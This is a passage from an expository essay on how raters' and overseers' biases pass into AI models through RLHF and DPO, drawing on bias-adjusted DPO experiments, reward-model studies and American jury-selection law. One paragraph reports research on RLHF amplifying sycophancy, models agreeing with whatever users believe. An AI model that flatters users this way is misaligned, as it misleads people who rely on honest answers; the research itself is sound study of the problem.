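If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds of recommending jail are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it recommends jail about 98 percent of the time, though 40 percent of raters preferred the fine. With β = 0.5 it would recommend jail 69 percent of the time, and with β = 1 it would match the raters' 60 percent.

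Even a small group of raters can have a large effect if no opposing group offsets it. Suppose a tenth of raters always choose jail and the rest are evenly split. Jail then wins 55 percent of comparisons, and with β = 0.1 the model recommends it 88 percent of the time. An equally large group that always chose the fine would cancel this effect. Drawing raters by lot from the public would help balance such groups, but would not remove a leaning that most of the public shares.

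DPO has the same optimum. It rearranges the formula so that the reward gap between two answers depends only on the probabilities that the model and the reference give them, then fits the model's probabilities directly to the raters' choices.

The 98 percent figure is for perfect optimization with exactly measured preferences. Developers usually stop training before that point. A reward model also learns from many prompts at once, so its reward gap on any one question may not match the raters' odds.

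Real questions also have many possible answers, which makes the direction of the change harder to predict. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses models' tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if raters' log-odds favour agreeable answers on average. But under strong optimization, a few answers with unusually high rewards can reverse the direction. Raters do seem to favour agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

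### A bias planted in the ratings

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested amplification using simulated raters whose biases they knew. They took pairs of AI answers and signed each answer with a first name that suggested a Black or white woman or man. Sixty simulated raters, built to prefer women's names and names associated with Black people on average, voted on the pairs. The reference model had learned to use each group of names about equally often.

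The table shows how often the models used the favoured names before training, after ordinary DPO, and after bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the researchers' corrected version.

| Model and names | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters: women's names | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters: Black-associated names | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters: women's names | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
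| Llama, 8 billion parameters: Black-associated names | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

Twenty of the 60 raters belonged to a group that leaned against Black-associated names. When two answers differed only in the name, about two-thirds of the votes went to the one with the Black-associated name, yet the DPO models used such names about 99 percent of the time.

A preference for a signature is probably easy for a model to learn, because the signature appears in the same place in every answer and has nothing to do with the content. A punitive outlook could show up in many words, or only in answers about crime. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also used a dataset with 227 real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers and, about equally strongly, answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts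 of words), but it raised the share of formatted answers only from 58 to 62 percent, which could be due to chance.

The preference for formatting had still affected the trained model. When Ferrara and colleagues used the model's probabilities to predict which answers the raters would prefer, the predictions were more accurate for pairs that differed in formatting than for other pairs. A model can therefore learn a preference that doesn't clearly show in its answers.

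BA-DPO works by giving each rater a bias term, θ_k for rater k:

log-odds that rater k prefers answer 1 = r_1 − r_2 + θ_k × (d_1 − d_2).

Here d is 1 if an answer has the attribute, such as a woman's name, and 0 if it doesn't. Training gives a rater's choice less weight as evidence of quality when it fits their estimated bias, and more when it goes against that bias. This removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift towards the favoured names and, with real raters, about half of the extra length.

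The equation also shows why only the leaning that raters share matters. The model has no information about which rater made a choice, so it can reproduce the raters' average leaning but not each rater's departures from it. Ferrara and colleagues also tried an existing method, Group-DRO, which gives more weight to groups of raters that the model fits badly. It removed only 4 to 18 percent of the shift, because it corrects for disagreement between groups and every group shared this leaning.

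But the developer cannot tell from the raters' choices how large their average bias is. If every rater's bias θ_k rises by 1 and the reward for the attribute falls by 1, all the predicted choices stay the same. If nearly all raters prefer answers that recommend jail, their choices are equally consistent with jail being the better answer and with the raters being punitive. The developer therefore has to decide how often the model should recommend jail, for example by keeping the reference model's rate or setting a target. This is partly a value judgement, like choosing a decision threshold for bail.

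BA-DPO also corrects only the attributes that a developer names and can detect automatically. A program can easily count the months in a recommended sentence, but it would have more trouble detecting contempt in how an answer describes a defendant.

### Early models trained on different groups' ratings

Experiments with simulated raters can show that a model could pick up raters' dispositions, but not whether real people's dispositions are shared or strong enough for this to happen. Researchers have tested this by training separate models on ratings from different groups. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) did so with models that detect toxic comments. They grouped raters by self-described identity and found that identity affected how raters labelled comments about identity.

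In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people about fairness in content moderation. Each person saw 20 pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as Catholics or women. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high school education as for people with a degree, and 0.81 times as high for political independents as for Democrats. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly.

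The researchers then trained models to predict the answers of each group. Most models did not predict their own group best, as they should have if they had taken on that group's view of fairness. A model trained on Democrats' answers scored 57.7 percent on Democrats and 58.8 percent on Republicans, while a model trained on Republicans' answers scored 58.0 and 58.9 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent on this measure. A model trained on white participants' answers predicted non-white participants' answers better (58.4 percent) than a model trained on other non-white participants' answers did (55.6 percent).

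Models trained on answers from different gender, race and age groups differed significantly in overall accuracy. But accuracy also depends on how many answers each group supplied and how much its members agreed, so this is weak evidence that the models learned different values. The answers were also guesses about what the "average American" would say, because too few comments had labels giving people's own opinions. Such guesses may reveal little about the dispositions of the people who make them.

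### Liberal and conservative, female and male, White and Black feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) went further by training models that write answers. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

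The abstract reports differences between groups as percentages, such as men rating answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. These percentages come from odds ratios and are larger than the differences in how often people would agree with a statement. The last column of the table converts them, assuming that half of the comparison group would agree.

| Raters, with comparison group | Statement about the answer | Odds ratio | If 50% of the comparison group agree |
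|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | It is toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | It has a gender stereotype | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | It is emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | It is sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | It is emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | It is sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |

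The abstract also says that conservatives rated answers 27.9 percent higher on emotional awareness, but the correct figure is 27.1 percent, and 27.9 percent is the figure for sensitivity. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on toxicity.

For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used DPO to train one version of a model on each set. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, then scored the trained models' answers for emotional awareness (yes or no) and toxicity (from 0 to 1).

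Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, or about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback was 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant. The paper's introduction lists them as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points, which differ slightly from the figures in its results section.

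Some of these effects are large compared with the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 0.083, and the political difference was more than half that. But the difference in toxicity between women's and men's feedback was only about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. DPO uses only which of two answers got the higher rating, so a group's tendency to rate generously overall doesn't affect training. The models must differ for another reason, such as which answers each group preferred or how consistently its members chose them.

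GPT-4o-mini's scoring standards could also explain part of the difference. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time on average. Random scoring errors would tend to average out across many answers. But if GPT-4o-mini's standards for emotional awareness are closer to those of liberal raters, it would give higher scores to models trained on their feedback, even if the other models had learned their own raters' standards equally well. The scores therefore show that the groups' feedback had different effects, but not that one group's feedback made models more emotionally aware by everyone's standards.

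The groups also do not correspond to dispositions. Members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. A model trained on conservatives' feedback therefore learned from people who judged toxicity quite differently. Raters chosen because they judged alike might have a stronger effect on the model.

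The results were consistent across all seven models, but all were trained on ratings from the same people, including 138 Black participants and 208 who called themselves conservative or rather conservative. Ratings from a different sample of either group might produce a noticeably different model, and testing more models on the same ratings would not reveal this.

How the researchers processed the ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Using every rating separately cut toxicity by 0.242, averaging each answer's ratings cut it by 0.229, taking the majority's rating by 0.158, and keeping only answers on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Using every rating also provides more training data, which may explain some of its advantage. But averaging and majority voting both give one rating per answer, and averaging still did much better, perhaps because an average reflects how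 strongly the minority disagreed.

### Values from the pretrained model

Both the reference model and the reward model usually start as language models pretrained on text, so they have leanings before any rater is involved. Under the earlier formula, if the reference model recommended jail only 1 percent of the time, the same 60 percent preference among raters would raise that to 37 percent rather than 98 percent.

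Pretraining can also affect the reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they recorded the reward each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Llama-based models gave relatively higher rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about achievement. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

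The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. They then trained new reward models from each, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed only during the first third of training. Bringing them close together took roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

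Christian and colleagues also found that using a different preference dataset made little difference to the gap. Raters may still matter, since the researchers did not choose the datasets for having raters with different dispositions. One-word answers are also a narrow measure, because a reward model could score "freedom" above "love" without favoring either granting or denying bail.

Still, these results make it risky to infer raters' dispositions from a finished model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The models ranked the groups similarly by how well their opinions matched the rewards, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The models' raters may have had similar opinions, or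 the models may have learned from similar text. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it examined only finished models.

Training text is a plausible source of a model's political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in open models' training data with the stances the models expressed, and found a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. That is a small number of issues, and a correlation alone cannot show whether raters also pushed the models in the same direction.

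### How to test for an imprint of punitiveness

Researchers can separate the effect of raters from that of pretraining by training several base models separately on each rater group's feedback. Suppose one base model recommends jail in 30 percent of cases after training on lenient raters' feedback and in 50 percent after training on punitive raters' feedback, while a second base model does so in 45 and 65 percent. The choice of raters would then change the rate by 20 points, and the choice of base model would change it by 15.

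Ali and colleagues used a design of this kind with seven base models. The liberal-trained and conservative-trained versions of each model started out identical, so pretraining cannot explain why they differed. These results are therefore compatible with those of Christian and colleagues. Pretraining is still a serious rival explanation for the opinions that Elle found in finished models.

Whether training on ratings passes a rater's punitiveness to the model appears to be untested. Ali and colleagues grouped raters by gender, politics and ethnicity, Lerner and colleagues used similar categories, and the biases planted in the BA-DPO experiment concerned names. Conservative raters cannot stand in for punitive ones, because demographic and political categories only weakly predict an individual's ratings.

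A direct test would use raters' decisions on many realistic cases to select a punitive group and a comparison group. Both groups would then compare the same answers, including pairs that differ mainly in harshness, because comparing equally harsh answers would reveal little about punitiveness. The groups would need the same instructions and working conditions so that researchers did not mistake distress or confusion for a disposition. Testing several separate samples of punitive raters would show whether the result depended on a few individuals. The researchers could measure the outcome by counting recommendations for jail or adding up recommended months, which would avoid relying on another AI's standards. To find out whether the effect lasts, they would also have to test the models again after further training on other material.

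The size of the effect is hard to predict. Suppose punitive raters choose the harsher answer 60 percent of the time and lenient raters 40 percent, as in the earlier example of jurors who support or oppose the death penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that chooses each answer equally often, the formula implies that the punitive group's model would choose the harsher answer 98 percent of the time and the lenient group's model 2 percent. Ali and colleagues found differences of 3 to 5 points, which suggests that the real effect could be far smaller, although their groups were much more mixed.

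Overseers' decisions could pass on a disposition more directly than pairwise choices, because a record of the loans or releases people approved reflects how strict they are in general, which pairwise choices do not. If a bank's officers refuse every applicant whose risk of default is above 10 percent, a model trained to imitate their decisions will learn roughly the same cut-off. If the bank then replaced its strictest officers, the model's recommendations might remain as strict as before.

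## Screening overseers and raters

If a bank trains a model on its loan officers' decisions, the model may remain as strict as those officers long after the bank replaces them, so the bank has a reason to identify strict candidates before hiring. Courts have long screened jurors for their attitudes, and some AI developers screen the people who rate their models' answers.

### Questioning jurors

Before an American trial, the judge and lawyers question potential jurors in a stage called voir dire. Either side can challenge a person for cause, such as a connection to someone in the case. Each side also has a limited number of peremptory challenges, which usually need no stated reason, though the law forbids using them to exclude people because of race.

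Lawyers use these challenges to seek a favourable jury, and a small industry of consultants advises them using surveys and intuition. Ellsworth writes that the little evidence available doesn't suggest these methods give either side much control over the verdict. She adds that people choosing among many candidates for a few places tend to see differences where there are few or none. An employer interviewing would-be overseers could easily make the same mistake.

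*Juror Bias* (1980), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, proposed using the Legal Attitudes Questionnaire to choose peremptory challenges. The questionnaire's 30 items sort people into those inclined to believe the police and prosecution, those inclined to believe defendants, and those with no strong leaning. Researchers gave it to 117 jurors from real criminal trials and interviewed them about their experiences. The pro-prosecution group was two to five times as likely as either of the other groups to show each of the conviction-prone biases studied.

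The evidence of bias came from the interviews, so the result may partly show that people repeat in conversation what they wrote on a form. Legal authoritarianism only weakly predicted votes in the homicide trial that Cowan and colleagues used.

Jury selection also has a safeguard that most workplaces lack. The prosecution removes people who seem lenient and the defence removes people who seem harsh, so their efforts partly cancel out. When an organisation screens its own overseers, there is no opposing party to offset its choices.

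### What a weak predictor can achieve

Suppose an organisation wants less severe overseers and has a questionnaire that correlates 0.2 with severity. It rejects the fifth of candidates with the highest scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and the average score of the remaining candidates is

−φ(0.84) / 0.8 = −0.28 / 0.8 = −0.35,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The screen therefore lowers the average questionnaire score by 0.35 standard deviations. But with a correlation of 0.2, average severity falls by only a fifth as much:

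0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 standard deviations.

If overseers' detention rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average rate would fall by about a third of a point.

The screen would also reject mostly the wrong people. If severity is normally distributed too, only about 28 percent of the rejected candidates would belong to the most severe fifth, compared with 20 percent if the organisation rejected candidates at random. The standard deviation of severity among the remaining candidates would be less than 1 percent smaller, so a defendant's outcome would depend on the choice of overseer nearly as much as it did without the screen.

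Screening with a better test, one whose scores correlated 0.6 with severity, would lower average severity by 0.21 standard deviations, and about half of the rejected candidates would be in the most severe fifth. Asking candidates to decide realistic cases might provide such a test, though those who want the job have a reason to give the answers they think the employer wants.

The figure of 0.2 may also understate how well attitudes predict severity. It is roughly the correlation between death penalty attitudes and a single verdict, which is a noisy measure of a person's severity. The same attitudes might better predict someone's average severity over hundreds of cases.

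### Death qualification and the Supreme Court

Even a weak screen has a predictable effect if it always pushes in the same direction. In the experiment by Cowan and colleagues, about a tenth of participants were excludable under death qualification. Removing them raised the share of guilty first votes only from about 75 to 78 percent. But if courts drew 12-person juries at random from such a pool, about 73 percent would include at least one excludable juror. Death qualification removes all such jurors, which could matter when a verdict must be unanimous.

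Some states once excluded many more potential jurors. At a 1960 murder trial in Illinois, the judge said he wanted to "get these conscientious objectors out of the way", and the prosecution removed 47 people because of their attitudes to the death penalty, though only five had explicitly said they would never vote for it.

In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence imposed by a jury from which people with scruples against capital punishment had been excluded. It let the conviction stand, finding the evidence that such juries favour the prosecution on guilt "too tentative and fragmentary". The defence had cited two studies of college students and an early summary of Zeisel's interviews with jurors.

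The Court rejected the sentence without needing studies. Illinois juries could choose between prison and death, so jurors' general views were bound to affect the choice. A jury without anyone who doubted the death penalty could not represent a country where 42 percent of people supported it and 47 percent opposed it. States could still exclude anyone who would automatically vote against death. But the Court left open whether a future defendant might prove that even this narrower exclusion biased the jury's decision on guilt.

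Ardia McCree argued that excluding people who would never vote for the death penalty made juries more likely to convict. An Arkansas judge had excluded eight such people from his jury, which convicted him of murder and sentenced him to life in prison. Two lower federal courts ruled in his favour, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986).

The majority first criticised the research. Only six of McCree's 15 studies measured the effect on decisions about guilt. The Court had found three of those inadequate in 1968, and the other three did not use sworn jurors in real cases. Only Cowan and colleagues had tried to account for "nullifiers", people whose opposition to the death penalty would stop them judging guilt fairly. Courts may exclude nullifiers anyway, and they made up about 37 percent of the excludable people Cowan and colleagues identified, so studies that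 ignored them may have overstated the bias caused by removing everyone else.

The Court then assumed the studies were right and upheld the practice anyway. It defined an impartial jury as one whose members will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts, and McCree accepted that each of his jurors met that standard. The same 12 people could have been chosen by chance, and the majority could not see why selecting them under a rule would make the jury biased. It also thought balancing jurors' views would be hopelessly impractical, and that Arkansas had a legitimate interest in having one jury decide both guilt and punishment.

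Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that the bias lay in the selection process rather than in any juror. He pointed out that the 12 jurors in *Witherspoon* could also have been chosen by chance, yet the Court had thrown out the sentence because of how the state selected them.

Marshall's argument is stronger for an organisation that makes thousands of decisions, whatever the Constitution requires. Harsh and lenient panels that arise by chance tend to balance out over that many decisions, but a rule that excludes the most lenient people makes decisions harsher on average, even if every overseer is conscientious.

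Screening by attitude can also change a group's racial make-up. The Death Penalty Information Center (2026) describes a study of 11 capital jury selections in Wake County, North Carolina, in which death qualification removed 27 percent of Black candidates and 12 percent of white ones. In 12 trials in Duval County, Florida, it removed over 40 percent of Black women and 16 percent of white men. A Florida prisoner used the Duval County study to challenge his death sentence, but the state's supreme court rejected the challenge in December 2025, mainly because he brought it too late.

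### How AI developers have chosen raters

OpenAI's early researchers had no answer key for testing raters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues gave contractors written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged. Quality control was difficult because many pairs of outputs were so similar that neither was clearly better.

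Three years later, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the researchers wanted people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful outputs. They tested how well candidates agreed with them about sensitive content and how to rank answers, and graded candidates' written responses to sensitive prompts. Agreement below 75 percent counted against candidates but did not automatically rule them out.

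The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce a more uniform group, but it was meant to select raters who agreed with the researchers, which these figures don't measure.

The unscreened raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older GPT-3's, so the model had not simply learned tastes peculiar to the screened group. But the test measured overall quality across mostly ordinary requests, so it could easily miss a difference in how the two groups would judge the few answers where their dispositions mattered.

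In 2022, Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. It mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Companies have since disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, found that OpenAI gave no further information about how it hired, selected or prepared raters for its models from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that it worked with data work platforms that manage the workers, and it described the workers' tasks in general terms. These documents therefore do not show whether either company still screens raters for agreement.

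### Whose standard the screen applies

The main objection to screening for agreement is that it favours candidates who share the screener's disposition. Suppose researchers mark 30 of 100 test answers unsafe. A strict candidate ranks the answers from safest to most harmful exactly as they do, but marks 60 unsafe, including all of their 30. She agrees with them on 70 answers. A careless candidate also marks 30 unsafe, but only 20 of those are among the researchers' 30, so he agrees with them on 80 answers. A 75 percent cut-off would reject her and accept him, even though she is better at recognising harm.

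Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers". Whether this is a fault depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can serve as a representative group with its own authority to help decide how the system behaves.

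Screening raters for agreement with the designers makes sense only when the raters' job is to apply the designers' views. If a company wants to know what the public finds offensive, rejecting people who disagree with its staff defeats the purpose. Coyne also warns that a company might advertise its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of their judgments. The company would then appear to have handed over some of its responsibility for harmful outputs while still bearing all of it.

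One reply is that a developer can screen for skill instead. If the strict candidate scored the answers from 0 to 10, she would score every answer the researchers call unsafe higher than every answer they call safe, which would give her a perfect result on the ranking measure that Mishra and colleagues use to assess raters' responsiveness to severity. The developer could hire her and set its own threshold for what counts as unsafe. It would still be choosing a threshold, but it would do so openly and would not lose a good rater.

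This reply works only if the researchers' ranking is a fair standard. Mishra and colleagues also tested their measures on ratings of online comments, using the rest of the crowd as the reference. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best, perhaps because the comments came from websites popular with people their age and they knew the slang. Among groups for whom religion was important, higher ratings were a less reliable sign of greater severity. A developer that kept only the raters who did best on these measures might think it was selecting for skill while losing many religious raters.

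Mishra and colleagues propose selecting the most responsive raters from every group, which would preserve the mix of groups. But if raters in every group are judged against the same reference, the method could favour those who think most like the majority. Jury selection seems to have a similar effect. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Lynch and Haney found that the Black prospective jurors who remained after death qualification in one California county were unrepresentative of their peers.

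Raters can be screened for self-consistency without reference answers. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency affects the result when their ratings are combined, so removing inconsistent raters could change that result as well as reduce noise.

Screeners can more easily separate an overseer's skill from their own views when they can see how the overseer's decisions turned out. A court can compare a judge's releases with later arrests, and a bank can compare approved loans with defaults. Even then, the organisation must decide which outcomes count. But no later event shows whether a rater was right that a joke about a religion was too offensive for a chatbot to tell.

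### Training and written guidelines

A developer can also write down its standard and train people to apply it. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. At first, OpenAI asked them whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they had to guess too much about how people would use it. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class.

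Instructions can also set the trade-off between errors. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A developer can therefore ask for a different threshold without replacing its raters.

Raters' dispositions can influence their judgments more when instructions are vague. Coyne notes that OpenAI's guidelines told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't make clear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own values. Raters may choose differently, which Coyne suggests partly explains why they often disagree.

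Clear instructions may not change how people decide. Ellsworth observes that jurors don't seem to spend much time comparing their conclusions with the standard of proof, even after a judge has explained it. Many choose a simple story about what happened and then pick a verdict to match how serious the crime seems. An overseer could likewise read a guideline on acceptable risk and still use a personal threshold.

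Written guidelines also reflect their writers' values. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, a language model compares answers using written principles, and these comparisons replace some human ratings. Coyne points out that the principles reflect some of the designers' preferences, and that the model's interpretation of them draws on its training text. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles.

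If an organisation publishes a written standard, people can read and dispute it. A company that instead hires only people who agree with its staff may never have to state what they agree on.

Training and guidelines also let a developer keep people whom a crude screen would reject, but apparently no one has tested whether they reduce differences in severity more than screening does. A developer could test this by giving detailed guidelines to a random half of an unscreened group, having both halves and a separate screened group score the same answers, and comparing how much severity varies within each of the three groups.

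## Combining many judgments

An organisation that can't find or train neutral overseers can have several people judge each case and combine their answers. Combining answers works well against errors peculiar to each person, but less well against errors that people share.

### What averaging removes

Suppose n people each estimate a defendant's risk, and each estimate contains an error with variance σ². If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

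(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding people shrinks the second term but does not change ρσ². The table shows how much of a single person's error variance remains in the average.

| People | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% |
| 12 | 8% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their judgments can't reduce the error variance below 20 percent of a single judge's, however many judges there are. Adding two judges to the first reduces the variance more than adding the next nine.

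Errors become correlated when a misleading detail in the file fools several people at once. AI advice can have the same effect. If every member of a panel gives the AI's estimate half the weight, half of the AI's error (in log-odds) stays in the panel's average, however large the panel. Collecting people's judgments before they see the recommendation would at least keep the AI's errors separate from their own.

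If all 12 judges put every defendant's risk ten points too high, so does their average.

### Panels that vote

Most panels vote rather than average, as in courts where three judges hear an appeal. Majority voting reduces the influence of judges with unusual views, but it makes no difference when the court is evenly split. Suppose 20 percent of a court's judges would detain a certain defendant. A judge picked at random detains him 20 percent of the time, but a random panel of three, deciding by majority, does so only about 10 percent of the time. If half the judges would detain him, the panel does so half the time, as often as a single judge would.

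If three judges agree about the risk and differ only in their thresholds, the panel applies the middle threshold. Replacing the middle judge could therefore change many decisions, but replacing the harshest judge with an even harsher one would change none.

That assumes the judges don't influence one another. Jurors do influence one another, but usually not enough to overturn the initial majority. For their 1966 book, Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials. Devine and colleagues report that the majority's choice on the first ballot became the verdict more than 90 percent of the time. Ellsworth thinks this "nine out of ten" rule exaggerates how closely verdicts follow the first ballot, especially when a jury has to decide several counts or choose among several verdicts.

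Later figures are only slightly lower. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans used questionnaires from about 3,500 jurors to study felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries convicted in 89 percent of cases where a large majority (at least 8 of 12, for example) favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted in 87 percent of cases where a large majority favoured acquittal. These real juries did not show the pattern found in some mock-jury research, in which jurors arguing for acquittal win over their colleagues more easily. So there is little reason to expect deliberation to correct a panel that starts out harsh.

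Jurors who agree on a verdict can also disagree privately. Waters and Hans asked jurors what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". In 38 percent of trials, at least one juror said they would have decided differently from the jury. Some jurors may have answered with the view they held before deliberating, so this doesn't prove that they voted against their convictions.

If first votes largely decide verdicts, who sits on the panel matters a great deal. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues review, death-qualified juries had a conviction rate 19 percent higher than that of other juries. In another, juries convicted significantly less often when every member had thought before the trial that the defendant was probably not guilty.

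Evidence from real trials is less clear and concerns jurors' demographics rather than their attitudes. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* found that juries with richer and more religious members acquitted on fewer counts, while juries with more Black members convicted on fewer counts. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* found a link between jurors' race and their first votes only in Washington, in drug cases with minority defendants, and found no evidence that this link extended to the verdict.

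### Jury size and unanimity

In 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Williams v. Florida* that a criminal jury could have six members instead of 12. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* that the Court is now reconsidering that ruling in the appeal of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury convicted of practising with a suspended licence. Five other states use six-person juries in some criminal trials.

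Twelve scholars, including Ellsworth and Hans, filed a brief supporting Kian, *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026). They calculate that if a group makes up a tenth of the population, a random jury of 12 would include at least one member of it 72 percent of the time, and a jury of six would do so 47 percent of the time. The calculation applies to groups defined by attitudes as well as by race.

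The brief also cites Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which two people resisted a majority much better than one person alone, while the size of the majority made little difference. By the same arithmetic, 34 percent of 12-person juries would include at least two members of the minority, compared with 11 percent of six-person juries, so a dissenter on a smaller jury would be less likely to have an ally.

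Some of the mock-jury experiments listed by Devine and colleagues found that jury size made no difference to conviction rates. This is compatible with the brief, because small juries can have the same average conviction rate as large ones and still vary more from case to case. Calabresi and colleagues cite an estimate that six-person juries are four times as likely to award extremely high or low damages. They also report that larger juries deliberate longer and remember the evidence better, though smaller ones share speaking time more evenly. The brief is advocacy, but its sampling argument doesn't depend on which side it supports.

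A unanimity rule gives a minority more power than a majority rule does. American criminal juries must be unanimous, as the Supreme Court held in 2020. England and Wales dropped the requirement in 1967 and now accept a verdict with up to two dissenters, according to APPEAL (2024), a group that campaigns on miscarriages of justice. Under that rule, a minority needs three of the 12 jurors to block a verdict. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would have three or more members on only 11 percent of randomly selected juries. Under unanimity, one juror can block a verdict, though a lone dissenter often gives way.

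### Reviewing inconsistent decisions

Having three people decide every case triples the work, which is hard to justify for a five-minute bail hearing. It takes less work to assign each case to one person and send back only the decisions that look unusual.

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested this with 643 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time, with or without a price prediction from an algorithm. Others saw two apartments at a time and could revise either price. Some of these pairs were random, and in others an algorithm showed people two apartments that they had priced in the opposite order from most people.

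Compared with people who reviewed single estimates without help, those who saw the selected pairs changed more estimates, became more accurate and agreed more with one another. Price predictions had a larger effect, but an algorithm can make them only after learning from real prices. The pairs require only a record of how people rank the apartments, so the method can be used for judgments with no later outcome to check, such as whether a joke is offensive.

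Telling people that their ranking differed from the majority's had no significant effect. The choice of pairs was apparently enough to shift their judgments, so a reviewer can steer people towards the majority without telling them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recommend the method only where consistency is desirable, because elsewhere the variation may reflect people's knowledge or moral views.

The method also doesn't detect differences in severity. An overseer who ranks defendants from safest to riskiest exactly as colleagues do, but detains twice as many, would have no pairs in the wrong order. An organisation would also need to compare detention rates.

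### Majority labels and individual raters

Developers face a similar choice when several people rate the same AI output. If three of five raters call an answer harmful, a majority vote records it as harmful, just as if all five had agreed. Averaging the ratings gives 0.6, which researchers call a soft label. A developer can also keep all five ratings. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, keeping or averaging the ratings reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

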